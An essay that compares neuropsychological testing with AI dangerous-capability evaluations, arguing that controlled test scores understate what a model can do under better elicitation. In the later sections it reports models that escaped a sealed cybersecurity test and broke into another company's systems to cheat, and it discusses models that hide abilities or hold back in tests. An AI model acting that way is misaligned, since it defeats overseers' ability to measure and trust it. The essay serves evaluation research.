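# Standardised testing and peak performance: do controlled tests of AI systems understate what they can do?

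## How people are tested, and how AI systems are tested

A standardised test gives every examinee the same tasks, instructions, time limit and kind of setting. Psychologists have used such tests to compare people for more than a century, and AI developers and government institutes now apply the same idea to AI systems. Some of their tests, called dangerous-capability evaluations, test whether a system can do something that would enable serious harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack. In both fields, people often read the score as a measure of the best the examinee can do. Neuropsychologists, who study how brain injury and disease affect thinking and behaviour, have read scores this way for longer and have explained the reasons for their testing rules in some detail.

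### The test session

A neuropsychological examination usually begins with a question from someone else, such as a doctor who wants to know whether an older patient's memory complaints come from dementia or depression, or a court that wants to know how badly an accident has affected a claimant. According to StatPearls, an online reference work for clinicians, the neuropsychologist usually reads the medical records, interviews the patient for an hour or two, and then gives a series of tests, mostly with pencil and paper, at a table in a clinic or private office. The Institute of Medicine's *Psychological Testing in the Service of Disability Determination* (2015) cites a survey of 1,658 neuropsychologists, who put the typical evaluation at about six hours, with a range of half an hour to 25 hours.

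In Digit Span, part of a widely used intelligence test, the examinee hears strings of digits and repeats them forwards, then backwards. In the California Verbal Learning Test, the examinee learns a list of 16 words and later tries to recall and recognise them. Most neuropsychologists choose the set of tests to suit the patient, but they give each test as the publisher's manual prescribes, which is called standardised administration. The manual contains the word-for-word instructions, the time allowed and the scoring rules, often with sample answers.

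Much of the reason is the norms, which are the scores of a large comparison group who took the same test earlier under the same rules. Recalling nine words out of 16 means little alone, so the examiner compares that score with those of comparable people. On one common reading, a score two standard deviations or more below the average indicates at least moderate impairment. The same raw score may lead to different conclusions depending on the comparison group. The Institute of Medicine committee recommends norms from other Spanish speakers from Mexico when the examiner wants to find out whether a stroke has damaged the language of a Spanish speaker from Mexico. It recommends norms for the whole population when the aim is to describe how somebody functions relative to people of the same age in general.

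The norms apply only if the examiner follows the script. The committee warns that an examiner who gives extra guidance may overestimate the examinee's ability, and one who leaves out an example or a prompt may underestimate it. A patient who recalls more words after a hint really has recalled more words, but the comparison group had no hint, so the examiner can no longer use the norms to judge how good that performance is.

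Time limits also need care. *Overview of Psychological Testing* (Institute of Medicine, 2015), a chapter of the same volume, distinguishes speeded tests, on which everyone would get full marks given enough time, from power tests, on which everyone has enough time and only knowledge or skill limits the score. Most tests mix the two. A publisher may aim for 90 per cent of examinees to finish 90 per cent of the questions, so some people would have scored higher with more time.

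The rule about who may be in the room has caused the most argument. When the other side's expert examines a claimant, the claimant's lawyer may want an observer present to check that the expert gives the tests correctly and does not ask who was at fault. The National Academy of Neuropsychology, a professional body in the United States, objected to observers in a statement of May 1999. Defence lawyers later submitted that statement to the Michigan Supreme Court, in Tanoury, Nauts, McKinney & Dwaihy's *Index to Appendix for Defendants-Appellees' Supplemental Brief* (2021).

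The National Academy of Neuropsychology objected to observers on two main grounds. First, observers are a distraction, and the manuals of some leading tests already told examiners to keep them out. Second, the comparison group took the tests unobserved, so an observer adds an unknown influence that the norms do not cover. The academy cited research in which people under observation did worse on complex tasks and better on well-practised ones, a pattern that can make a patient's deficit look larger than it is. It also objected to one-way mirrors and cameras, but allowed exceptions, including for psychologists in training and for a parent whose presence calms a child.

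The two reasons for excluding observers have different aims. If an observer distracts the examinee, removing the observer helps the examinee do well. The argument from norms is about keeping test conditions the same, so it would hold even if an observer made everybody do better. The exception for the calming parent gives up some of that sameness for a better performance.

Both aims also appear in the 2007 practice guidelines of the American Academy of Clinical Neuropsychology, included in the same court filing. Neuropsychologists attend to lighting and seating, put the patient at ease and encourage effort, so that anxiety or discomfort does not interfere. Patients who tire easily may need more than one session. The guidelines also permit "testing limits", in which the examiner gives extra time or changes the demands of a task to see whether the patient can then do it. The examiner must label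 such results and not use the standard norms to describe them. Clinicians evidently expect some patients to do better outside the standard conditions.

Neuropsychological tests are said to estimate a person's peak performance because examinees work in a quiet room and are encouraged to do well. Hernandez makes the claim strongly in a conference abstract, *Repeated and Brief Assessment of Real-World Cognitive Performance and Influencing Factors*, which says that conventional testing gives a snapshot of "cognitive capacity under optimal conditions", in contrast to short tests that people take on their phones during an ordinary day. General accounts of the field are usually more careful and say that the tests "at times" offer an estimate of peak performance. This caution is sensible because, as the Institute of Medicine committee explains, treating a score as a measure of ability presumes that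 the examinee made a full and sustained effort, which pain, fatigue, medication or psychiatric symptoms can prevent. Whether quiet rooms actually raise scores is a question for experiments.

### Maximum and typical performance

The claim about peaks draws on a distinction made by the American psychologist Lee Cronbach in 1949. *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities* (Klehe and Latham, 2008) describes how Cronbach divided tests for selecting employees into two kinds. Tests of maximum performance, such as reasoning or skills tests, encourage candidates to earn the best score they can. Tests of typical performance are meant to show "not what the person can do but what he does", in Cronbach's words. His example was courtesy. Almost any applicant can be polite for an afternoon, but the employer wants to know whether the employee will stay polite after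 they stop trying to impress.

In 1988 Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Larry Fogli carried the distinction over from tests to work itself. They named three conditions under which a worker's performance counts as maximum, and Klehe and Anderson, in *Working Hard and Working Smart* (2007), set out the reasoning behind each:

- The worker knows that an evaluation is going on. Someone who knows that a supervisor is watching has little choice but to work on the task, so effort goes in the right direction.
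- The worker has heard and accepted an instruction to do as well as possible. This raises the level of effort.
- The task is short enough for the worker to keep attention on it. Persistence then hardly comes into it.

Supermarket cashiers, whom these researchers also studied, illustrate the difference. A cashier is close to maximum performance when she knows she is being timed, has agreed to go as fast as she can and has to keep it up for only a few minutes. Her typical performance is her average speed over weeks of ordinary shifts, with nobody urging her on. Sackett and colleagues treated the two as ends of a continuum, so a situation can only be nearer to the maximum than another. The third condition, short duration, is especially flexible. Many studies have measured maximum performance over a few minutes, but Klehe and Latham used five days in a study of teamwork among business students,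 because a few minutes would have given the students' peers too little to judge.

A neuropsychological session clearly meets the first two conditions, at least when the patient cooperates. It is less certain to meet the third. Digit Span takes only minutes, but it may come in the fifth hour of a six-hour day. The American Academy of Clinical Neuropsychology notes that when a patient does well on an attention test early in the day and poorly on another towards the end, the lower score may reflect tiredness.

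All three conditions concern motivation. They give reason to believe that the examinee is trying, but they leave open whether the examinee has the best equipment, the best method or enough practice. Researchers on job performance could reasonably set those matters aside. The cashier uses the same till in the typical and the maximum situation, and Klehe and Anderson assumed that a person's knowledge and skills also stay the same, so that an increase in effort would account for an increase in performance. Maximum performance is what an examinee can do when trying as hard as possible under favourable conditions. The three conditions of 1988 secure mainly the effort, but with AI systems the favourable conditions become much more important.

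### An AI evaluation in the same terms

An AI evaluation tests a model, a program trained on large amounts of data that usually reads text and writes text in reply. The text it receives at the start is called the prompt. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, publishes a software package called Inspect for running evaluations. Inspect's guide divides each evaluation into three parts: a dataset of tasks, each usually with a correct answer or guidance for grading; a solver, the procedure that gets an answer out of the model; and a scorer, which marks the answer by comparing text, by using another model to grade it, or by a method the evaluator devises.

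For a set of exam questions, the solver can simply send each question to the model once and keep the reply. A cyberattack takes many steps, so it needs a more elaborate solver. Suppose the task is to break into a deliberately insecure server and retrieve a secret string of characters. The evaluator sets up the server in a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off so that the model can't do damage outside it. A program around the model, called a scaffold, gives it tools, keeps its notes and controls when it acts again. The scaffold first sends the model a prompt that describes the task and lists the tools. The model replies with a command, and the scaffold runs it in the sandbox and returns the output. This repeats, perhaps hundreds of times, until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit. One complete attempt, from the prompt to the final answer or cut-off, is called a trajectory.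 The scorer then checks whether the submitted string matches the secret one.

The limit is often a token budget, a cap on how much text the model may read and write in one attempt, counted in word-pieces called tokens. UK AISI's reference pages for Inspect also list limits on messages, turns, elapsed time and money, and a setting for repeating each task. Repetition matters because a model's output is usually partly random, so one attempt may fail where the next succeeds. If the model retrieves the string in four of ten attempts, the evaluator can report a success rate of 40 per cent for that task.

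| Neuropsychological session | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Patient | Model |
| Examiner | Scaffold and scorer |
| Script in the manual | Prompt |
| Pencil, paper and test materials | Software tools |
| Quiet room | Sandbox |
| Time limit | Token budget and other limits |
| Usually one sitting | Several trajectories for each task |
| Comparison with norms | Success rate, sometimes beside human results |

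The parts correspond fairly well, but not all the reasons behind them carry over. An evaluator who asks whether a model can carry out a given attack has little use for norms. The test is more like a driving test, which candidates pass or fail against a fixed standard, as the Institute of Medicine committee remarks. Keeping conditions the same still matters for comparing two models, or this year's version with last year's, but it matters much less for finding out what a single model could do if someone misused it. In that case, the neuropsychologist's main reason for never departing from the script is much weaker.

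AI evaluators also have no established manual to depart from. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments by March 2026 on a draft guide to automated tests of language models. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on the website of Singapore's AI safety institute, does not cover tests of AI agents, which act over many steps with tools. Many of its practices apply to such tests, but agents raise further questions about their reliability, the design of the scaffold and the set-up of the sandbox. In practice the evaluator settles these questions. Choosing the prompt, tools, budget and any further training to draw out what a model can do is called elicitation, and the result of an AI evaluation reflects these choices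 as well as the model. Elicitation has no close equivalent in the clinic, where patients arrive with their own abilities and the test's publisher supplies the rest.

Sackett's three conditions are also awkward to apply to AI models. An evaluator can write in the prompt that this is a test and that the model should do its best, but it would take separate evidence to show that those words affect a model as they affect a cashier. The third condition, a short task, helps people because their attention flags on long ones, but it may hinder a model. Models do not get bored, though long attempts bring other difficulties, and a tight token budget may cut off a trajectory that was about to succeed. Repeating a test is easier with a model. A patient who takes the same word list twice remembers some of the words, whereas a model starts each trajectory afresh unless the scaffold includes notes from the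 last one, so an evaluator can run the same task a hundred times if there is enough money.

### What a low score decides

A developer must decide whether to release a model and, if so, with what safeguards. If the model scores low on a dangerous-capability evaluation, the developer can argue that it failed to carry out the attack, so people who obtain it could not use it to do so either, and releasing it therefore adds little danger of that kind. A regulator or outside reviewer may accept the same argument. If the argument is sound, the developer can avoid the expense of safeguards that would also hinder legitimate users.

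The weak point is the move from the first step to the second. A high score is comparatively easy to interpret. If the model retrieved the secret string and the answer had not leaked to it beforehand, the model can do the task under those conditions. A low score may mean that the model lacks the skill, but the prompt may also have been confusing, a necessary tool may have been missing, the budget may have run out, or the model may not have made a full effort. Clinicians face the same problem, and the Institute of Medicine committee reminds examiners that a poor score does not always mean a real impairment. A clinician can retest the patient next month, but a developer who has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, cannot recall them, and anyone who has downloaded them can keep trying better tools and more training for years.

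Someone making a disability claim may gain from a low score, so examiners check for effort. An AI developer may also gain from a low score in a release decision, but often runs the test itself. This can affect the result even if nobody cheats, because a team with a launch date and a low score has little reason to spend another month improving the scaffold.

Much then depends on who might use the model. The test is meant to put an upper bound on what a particular person or group, called the actor, could do with it. The actor might be a lone amateur with a laptop or a well-funded criminal group with its own programmers. Neither has to use the evaluator's prompt, tools or token budget. The evaluator fixed those conditions for good reasons, including comparability and cost. Does a score obtained under them show the most the model can do, or could another user beat it?

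## Does a quiet room show a person's best?

If a standard neuropsychological test measures a person's best performance, their score should fall when they take it somewhere noisier and should not rise much when they retake it. Researchers have tested both changes, mostly for other reasons. Noise and the presence of other people seem to make little difference to most people's scores on short tests, but retaking a test can make a very large difference.

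### A noisier room

In *Cleveland Clinic Cognitive Battery (C3B)*, Rao, Galioto and colleagues (2023) describe a ten-minute tablet test for early memory problems in older patients. They checked whether the private room matters because most primary care clinics have no quiet room to spare for the test.

Twenty-nine healthy older adults (the abstract gives 30) took the test twice, an hour apart, once in a private room and once in a busy hospital waiting room. Some started in the private room and others in the waiting room, so that practice would not favour either. In one part of the test, people see seven symbols on a checkerboard for ten seconds and then put them back from memory. In the other, they match symbols to digits as fast as they can for two minutes. Neither score differed significantly between the rooms. The p-value for the memory part was .09, which means that if the room made no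 difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eleven.

This is weak evidence that the room does not matter. With 29 people, a comparison of this kind is likely to detect only a fairly large effect, about half a standard deviation of the differences between each person's two scores, so it could easily miss a modest benefit from the private room. The participants also wore noise-cancelling headphones in both places, so the result is little evidence about the effect of noise. It does support giving this test in a waiting room with headphones, which is what the clinic wanted to know.

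*Impacts of Environmental Distractions and Interruptions on Unsupervised Digital Cognitive Assessments* (Welhaf, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) draws on far more data. For a week, 417 older adults, 37 with very mild dementia and the rest cognitively normal, took very short smartphone tests up to four times a day, wherever they were. They matched abstract shapes at speed, learned the prices of shopping items, and remembered where three objects sat on a grid. Each time, the app asked where they were and who was with them, and afterwards whether anything had interrupted them. The average participant completed 23 sessions, so the researchers could compare each person's results across settings.

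Across the whole group, no overall effect of place or company was larger than 0.09 standard deviations. Participants got slightly more prices wrong away from home (35 per cent, against 33 per cent at home) but matched shapes slightly faster there, though the difference in speed may be chance. Participants did a little worse with both distractions, getting 36 per cent of prices wrong when they were away from home and in company, compared with 32 per cent when they were at home alone.

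The participants with very mild dementia had more trouble with the grid. They placed the objects about 17 per cent further from the right squares when they were out and in company than when they were at home alone. There were only 37 of these participants, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

The researchers did not assign people to these settings, which limits what the comparison can show. About four sessions in five took place at home, and the researchers suspect that some people skipped the test when they were out, perhaps in the places that would have distracted them most. A home may also have a television on, so it is a poor substitute for a clinic. However, the pattern stayed much the same when the researchers left out the sessions in which participants reported an interruption, about one in eight.

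Interruptions probably lower test scores somewhat. Liu, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Self-administered Web-Based Tests of Executive Functioning and Perceptual Speed*, gave two online tests to a panel recruited to represent American adults, with more than 6,000 usable results for each. In one test, people picked which of five drawings matched a target, averaging about 42 correct answers in three minutes. Those who reported an interruption got 0.9 fewer correct, about a tenth of a standard deviation. People who watched television during the test got 1.4 fewer, and the few who were texting or checking email got 2.9 fewer. These comparisons are between different people, and those who answer email during a test may be less careful test-takers in any setting.

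Ordinary distraction probably lowers a healthy adult's score on a test lasting a few minutes by around a tenth of a standard deviation. The effect might be larger over a six-hour examination, which none of these studies tried. Clinics still have a good reason to keep the quiet room. If noise lowers the scores of patients with dementia more than those of the healthy people who supplied the norms, a noisy session will make a patient's impairment look worse than it is.

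### A second attempt, and a tenth

A person in a quiet room may still score well below their best because the task is new to them. *Cognitive Reserve in Young and Old Healthy Subjects* (Zihl, Fink and colleagues, 2014) measured this effect by giving people the same test ten times in a row.

The researchers used the digit symbol substitution test, a pencil-and-paper task. A key shows nine symbols, each paired with a digit from 1 to 9. The rest of the sheet is a long series of digits with a blank under each, and the examinee draws in as many of the matching symbols as possible before time runs out. The researchers cut the usual 120 seconds to 90 so that practised participants would not run out of items. Participants rested their hands for a minute between trials. The symbols came in the same order every time.

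| | Ages 20–30 | Ages 57–74 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 140 | 140 |
| Mean score on the first trial | 67.0 | 47.3 |
| Mean gain from first to best trial | 25.5 | 18.9 |
| Mean best score, as printed | 89.3 | 63.7 |
| Average number of trials to reach half the gain | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Correlation between first score and gain | −.12 | .09 |

The average gain was 38 per cent of the first score in the younger group and 40 per cent in the older one. Gains calculated from the printed best scores are somewhat smaller, at 22.3 and 16.5 items, but still about a third of the first score. Zihl and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

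In less than half an hour, the participants' scores improved by roughly two standard deviations or more, measured against the spread of first-trial scores. That is a large change by clinical standards, under which a score two standard deviations below average can count as a sign of at least moderate impairment. By the end, the older group scored almost as well as the younger group had on its first trial.

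The first score also gave no useful indication of whether someone would gain 15 items or 35. Gains varied a lot, with a standard deviation of ten items in the younger group, and neither correlation between first score and gain was distinguishable from zero.

First scores still ranked people tolerably well, because someone who starts high and gains an average amount also finishes high. The published spreads imply a correlation between first and best scores of roughly .6 for the younger adults and .8 for the older ones. But a single sitting greatly understated what nearly all of them could reach half an hour later.

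Some of the gain must be luck. The average participant's score fell from one trial to the next between two and three times in the series, and picking the best of ten trials tends to select a lucky one. Suppose a person's scores varied only by chance, with a standard deviation of four items. Their best of ten trials would then be about six items above their usual score, on average. Luck of that size would account for only about a quarter of a 25-item gain.

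Another part of the improvement probably came from learning this particular sheet. The speed test that Rao and colleagues developed is similar, except that the tablet makes up a new key of symbols and digits each time. When 30 healthy older adults took it twice, two weeks apart, their average rose from 44.4 to 45.7, a difference that chance could easily explain. The comparison is rough, because two sittings a fortnight apart are very different from ten in a row, but it suggests that people in the German experiment owed much of their improvement to learning the nine pairs and their order. Zihl and colleagues suspect instead that some of the improvement came from spare capacity that the first trial had left unused, but repeating one sheet ten times cannot show whether practice revealed existing ability or created it.

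The researchers acknowledge that people might have kept improving with more trials, so even the best of the ten may not show the most they could do. They also don't know whether less educated people would gain as much, since everyone in the study had at least 13 years of education.

Psychologists call this approach testing the limits. Reinhold Kliegl, Jacqui Smith and Paul Baltes used it in research on ageing in 1989. The experimenter measures performance before and after practice, because a first attempt may not show a person's full capacity. Clinicians' guidelines permit "testing limits", a looser version of the same idea.

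### Giving help

Dynamic testing adds help to the practice. In an ordinary, static test, the examiner may not teach, so the test mostly measures what the person has already learned. In a dynamic test, someone who gets an item wrong receives a hint, then a more explicit one if the first is not enough. *Dynamic Testing in a Heterogeneous Clinical Sample* (Hendriks, Vogelaar and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with four steps, from general advice on how to approach the problem to a step-by-step demonstration. The person then takes a second test without help. The method draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's distinction between what people can do alone and what they can do with a more skilled partner.

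Hendriks and colleagues cite earlier research in which children learned more from graded hints than from practice alone, and in which trained patients with brain injuries improved more than untrained ones. Their own trial was less conclusive. Forty psychiatric patients in the Netherlands worked through ten puzzles made of geometric shapes, in the form "A is to B as C is to what?", and later did another ten. In between, 14 practised on six more puzzles with hints, 15 did the same six without hints, and 11 had no practice.

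The average score rose from 3.7 to 6.5 out of ten. Patients who got hints gained 3.6 points, those who only practised gained 2.6, and those who did neither gained 2.2. One would expect this order if hints help, but the groups were so small that the differences may be due to chance. Even the patients with no practice solved about two more puzzles out of ten, merely because they had taken the test once before.

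The trial also had equipment problems. Patients built their answers on a laptop by dragging shapes and pressing buttons to rotate, mirror or resize them. Some struggled to double-click or forgot what the buttons did, and some accidentally erased their answer and had to start again. A few sessions took as long as two and a half hours, and the researchers lost 22 per cent of their data to dropouts and technical faults. Even in a quiet room with a patient examiner, someone who reasons well but cannot use the mouse would score far lower on this test than they might on a pencil-and-paper version.

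### The best and the ordinary day

So far the question has been whether people could beat their test score under better conditions. Employers and doctors often want to know instead how a person will get on when nobody is testing them.

Sackett and colleagues compared supermarket cashiers' maximum and typical speed in two samples, of 635 and 735 people. According to Klehe and Latham, Robert Guion, who worked on personnel selection, later suggested that low correlations between measures of maximum and typical performance help explain why selection tests are poor predictors of job performance.

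A later meta-analysis, *The Relationship Between Typical and Maximum Performance*, combined the studies in this field and found a correlation of .42 between the two. Differences in maximum performance therefore account for about 18 per cent of the variation in typical performance. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 64 per cent of the people in the top half under test conditions will also be in the top half on an ordinary day, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

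The true correlation between typical and maximum performance may be higher than .42, because mismatched measures tend to lower a correlation. Sackett reviewed the published studies in 2007 and found that few made a fair comparison, which would use the same kind of measure for both, at the same level of detail, at the same time and with equal reliability. Workplace studies seldom meet these conditions, and laboratory experiments are too short to observe performance over months.

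Klehe and Latham tried to meet Sackett's conditions in a five-day study of teamwork. The 167 business students rated one another on the same scale for the five days and for ordinary weeks of term. Ability and motivation both predicted the ordinary ratings, but only ability predicted the ratings for the five days. Klehe and Anderson found something similar when 138 people spent an hour and a half looking up product prices on the web. Motivation rose under the maximum condition, and knowledge and skill then predicted the results better. Test conditions seem to reduce differences in effort, but they do not always raise performance. Klehe and Latham count two laboratory experiments in which people did better under maximum conditions and one in which they did not.

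Neuropsychologists discuss the same gap in terms of ecological validity, or how well a test score corresponds to a person's behaviour in everyday settings. Whoever referred a patient for testing may want to know whether the patient can hold down a job or live alone. *Neuropsychology and the Prediction of Everyday Functioning* (Marcotte, Schmitter-Edgecombe and colleagues, 2022) cites meta-analyses that attribute 21 to 27 per cent of the variation in everyday functioning to cognition (correlations of about .46 to .52). Estimates from single studies range from zero to 80 per cent.

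One common explanation is that tests are easier than daily life. Diaz-Orueta, Blanco-Campal and colleagues (2020), in *Marrying Past and Present Neuropsychology*, accept that a room without distractions may help people do their best, but doubt that it reflects what daily life demands of them. At home, people have to decide what to do next, often with several tasks under way and nobody encouraging them. A patient who can concentrate for a short test may be unable to concentrate for a whole working day.

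But people can also do better in daily life than in the test. Marcotte and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps a to-do list and sets an alarm for taking medicine. This person may cope well at home but do badly on a test of remembering to do something later, because the test doesn't allow either aid. Measuring memory without aids is useful for diagnosis, but it underestimates what the person can do with them.

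Anxiety can have the same effect. Kashyap and Abramovitch (2021), in *Neuropsychological Research in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, point out that an examination may itself make people anxious and lower their scores, whereas in everyday life they may not feel judged. Some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder report more worry about their performance during testing, along with distracting thoughts. As a group, they tend to do poorly at redrawing a complicated figure from memory. Yet in one study that Kashyap and Abramovitch cite, their everyday memory was no worse than that of people without a psychiatric disorder. The evidence on this point is thin, and the figure test may simply measure a kind of memory that people rarely need. But if anxiety is the cause, the quiet room and the attentive examiner help lower the score, which is then not even an upper bound on how well these people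 do in everyday life.

Making tests more like real life, for example by asking people to sort pills into a box or shop in a virtual supermarket, doesn't guarantee better predictions. In a 2019 study by Ziemnik and Suchy, which Marcotte and colleagues describe, a task that required people to perform sequences of movements was better than a pillbox test at identifying who managed their medication correctly at home. A realistic test should be judged by how well it predicts the behaviour it imitates, and so far the evidence for many such tests is patchy.

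Standardisation makes scores comparable, but a standard score is only a baseline for estimating a person's best. Luck aside, someone who scores 47 on a first trial of the digit symbol test has a best of at least 47. How much higher it is depends on the person and on what practice, help or equipment they get. Neuropsychology therefore lends little support to treating an AI model's score under one set of conditions as the most it can do.

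## Deciding what the score is meant to show

How much it matters that a test understates a model's ability depends on what the score is used to decide. A buyer choosing between two models can tolerate a test that underrates both. Underrating a model is much more serious when a developer wants to release it because it failed to carry out a cyberattack in the test.

### Comparison, presence and absence

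People use evaluation scores to compare models, to show that a model can do something, and to argue that it can't. Standardised testing suits comparison best. If two models attempt the same tasks with the same prompt, tools and token budget, any difference between their scores comes from the models or from luck, and neither score has to be close to the model's best.

However, the ranking may hold only for that set-up. One model may do better with a bare prompt, and the other may do better when both have a web browser. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, argue that identical prompts can be unfair, because a prompt that suits one model may hinder another. They would compare each model's results under the conditions that suit it best. HELM, a large benchmarking project from 2022, used the same prompts for every model,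 on the view that prompts are part of the user's behaviour. The better method depends on what the tester wants to know. A company that will put one fixed prompt to whichever model it buys should test with that prompt. Someone who wants to know which model would be more dangerous in skilled hands should look for the best prompt for each.

One success may be enough to show that a model can do something, as when it retrieves a secret string that it could not have guessed. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, treat such a success as conclusive evidence that the model can do at least that much. One right answer to a question with four options proves little, since a guess is right a quarter of the time. Harding and Sharadin therefore ask for reliable success, though they accept that for some harmful abilities a single success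 may be a concern. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) separates claims that a capability is completely absent, partially present or robustly present. One genuine success rules out complete absence, but it takes many to show that the capability is robust.

A claim that a model cannot do something is much harder to support, because it covers every way somebody might use the model. Repeating the same test helps only a little. If a model's true success rate on a task is p, the chance that it fails 128 times in a row is (1 − p)^128, which drops below 5 per cent once p exceeds about 3/128, or 2.3 per cent. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives this figure as the upper limit on the success rate after 128 straight failures. Even that rate could be useful to an attacker, who would have about a 91 per cent chance of at least one success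 in 100 independent attempts.

The limit also applies only to the set-up tested. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) gave language models ordinary storytelling and problem-solving tasks and looked for solutions that relied on divine intervention, unexplained coincidence or the like. It found none in 300 trials, which put the upper limit on their rate at 1.2 per cent. The models did write such solutions when asked for them directly. The limit was a fair estimate for ordinary prompts, but it didn't measure what the models could produce on request.

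### The peak for a given actor

A claim of absence needs a ceiling, and the ceiling depends on who is using the model. Let s(m, e) be the expected score of model m under elicitation e, meaning its average over a very large number of attempts. Let E(A) be the set of all elicitations open to actor A, given that actor's skill, money and access. The peak is then

P(m, A) = the largest value of s(m, e) for any e in E(A).

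Suppose an evaluator tests the model under one elicitation, e₀, which the actor could also use. Since e₀ belongs to E(A), its score can't be higher than the highest score in that set, so

s(m, e₀) ≤ P(m, A).

The difference between the two sides is the elicitation gap. It is zero if the evaluator found the actor's best option and positive otherwise. The direction of the error therefore follows from the definition, and experiments are needed only to measure its size.

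Tests can greatly understate what a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo, a now long-outdated OpenAI model, exploited 5 per cent of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of software memory error. When Google's Project Naptime gave the same model a new scaffold, it exploited 71 per cent on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

An evaluator who tests several elicitation methods and keeps the best expected score will either raise the lower bound or leave it unchanged. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) describes tests as tracing an inner boundary of what a model can do, which better elicitation pushes outwards. The evaluator can report the distance to an outer boundary, but it is hard to find one that deserves any confidence.

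A recorded score can still exceed the peak for several reasons. One is that a few attempts may happen to go well. Picking the best of many set-ups increases this upward bias, just as picking a person's best of ten trials does. The evaluator can remove most of the bias by scoring the winning set-up on fresh attempts.

Leaked answers can also inflate a score. Harding and Sharadin cite research showing that GPT-4 had memorised most of a public dataset that researchers use to test causal reasoning. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) found that an early version of their own system for detecting security flaws scored a spurious 100 per cent because it read the names of the flaws from comments in the source code.

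A model can also cheat. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models had escaped from a sealed cybersecurity test, broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and obtained information there that helped them cheat on the test. The break-in was strong evidence of hacking ability, but the models' scores no longer fairly measured their ability to do the intended tasks.

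Finally, e₀ may lie outside E(A). The evaluator may have given the model a hint or a specialised tool that the actor could not reproduce, or tested it on a practice target easier than a real one.

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, derives a one-sided limit for a different reason, which is that a model may hide what it can do. A model can pretend not to tell two inputs apart, but it can't fake a distinction it is unable to make. Passing a suitable test therefore shows that the model can tell the inputs apart, while failing shows an inability to do so only if the model is cooperating. Mahran's proof concerns telling inputs apart, which a task may require but which is seldom enough to complete it.

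Hidden ability affects misuse only if the actor can use it, so a skill that a model concealed from everyone would not help criminals. The worrying case is a model that holds back in tests and then helps a criminal. Barnett and Thiergart point out that an AI system acting on its own might also use abilities that no person had managed to draw out. P(m, A) covers what a person could get from the model, so it does not bound this further risk.

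### One score, two actors

In this example, a novice can use a model only through a chat window, while a funded team has a copy of the model and can fine-tune it (train it further on its own examples). The scores below are invented success rates on a single hacking task, and for simplicity these are the only four elicitations that exist.

| Elicitation | Expected score | Open to the novice? | Open to the team? |
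|---|---|---|---|
| One question in the chat window | 4% | Yes | Yes |
| An afternoon of follow-up questions | 10% | Yes | Yes |
| The evaluator's scaffold and tools | 35% | No | Yes |
| The team's scaffold and a fine-tuned model | 70% | No | Yes |

The novice's peak is 10 per cent and the team's is 70. If the evaluator uses the scaffold and reports 35 per cent, the score is 25 points above the novice's peak and 35 points below the team's. An evaluator who asked only one question in the chat window would report 4 per cent, which is too low for both.

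*Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim made without specifying how the model was elicited is a claim about a testing configuration. To make a claim about risk, the evaluator also has to name the actor, and preferably a date. If someone publishes the evaluator's scaffold in a form the novice can install, the novice's peak rises from 10 per cent to at least 35 per cent, even though the model has not changed. Riegler and colleagues accept that the need for expertise to build a good scaffold holds back the typical attacker. They think this barrier hardly matters for state-backed groups and organised criminals, and that it disappears for everyone else once the scaffold is public.

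Peak performance on a test task is also only part of what an actor needs to do harm. According to CSIS, AI supplies some of the resources that an actor lacks. In one study it cites, non-experts with an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. If one in five of the internet-only group had succeeded, the success rate with the model would be about 54 per cent. But a trial in which 153 people did laboratory work found no significant effect of AI on completing a series of steps. That trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about current ones. It still shows why a score for written protocols should not be treated as a measure of success in practical work, for which a novice lacks materials and skill that a professional laboratory has.

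### Time limits

Short tasks help people keep up their effort. In Klehe and Anderson's price-search experiment, eight of the 150 volunteers walked out and gave up their reward, complaining that the task was too strenuous or too boring. With an AI agent, the main concern is instead that a limit on task length cuts off an attempt that would have succeeded.

School examinations raise a similar problem when pupils run out of time. Tijmstra and Bolsinova (2018), in *On the Importance of the Speed-Ability Trade-Off*, discuss whether examiners should ignore the questions a pupil never reached, mark them wrong, or adjust for them statistically. They argue that a timed test is meant to measure ability at the speed the test requires. Pupils who worked too slowly spent more time on each question they reached, so ignoring the rest overstates their ability at that speed. A different time limit could also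 rank the same pupils differently. For untimed tests, they quote the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who defined ability by the difficulty of a task a person has an even chance of completing "in infinite time".

The same reasoning applies to scoring an attempt that hit the token limit. The attempt is a real failure if the actor would face the same limit, perhaps because defenders would notice a slower attack. But if the actor could pay for more tokens, scoring it as a failure mistakes a limit on the evaluator's budget for a limit on the model's ability. Evaluators can count cut-offs separately from wrong answers, but they would need longer runs to find out how many of the cut-off attempts would have succeeded.

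### Revealing an ability or adding one

Practice, tools and fine-tuning all raise scores, which raises the question of whether they reveal an ability or add one. Harding and Sharadin suggest that most machine-learning researchers work with a simple view, on which a model has an ability if it reliably succeeds under some set of conditions. This is like defining peak performance without limiting the search for the best conditions to what a particular actor could do, and it allows conditions that supply the answer themselves. For example, a model told to answer 57 to every question will be correct when asked for the sum of 23 and 34.

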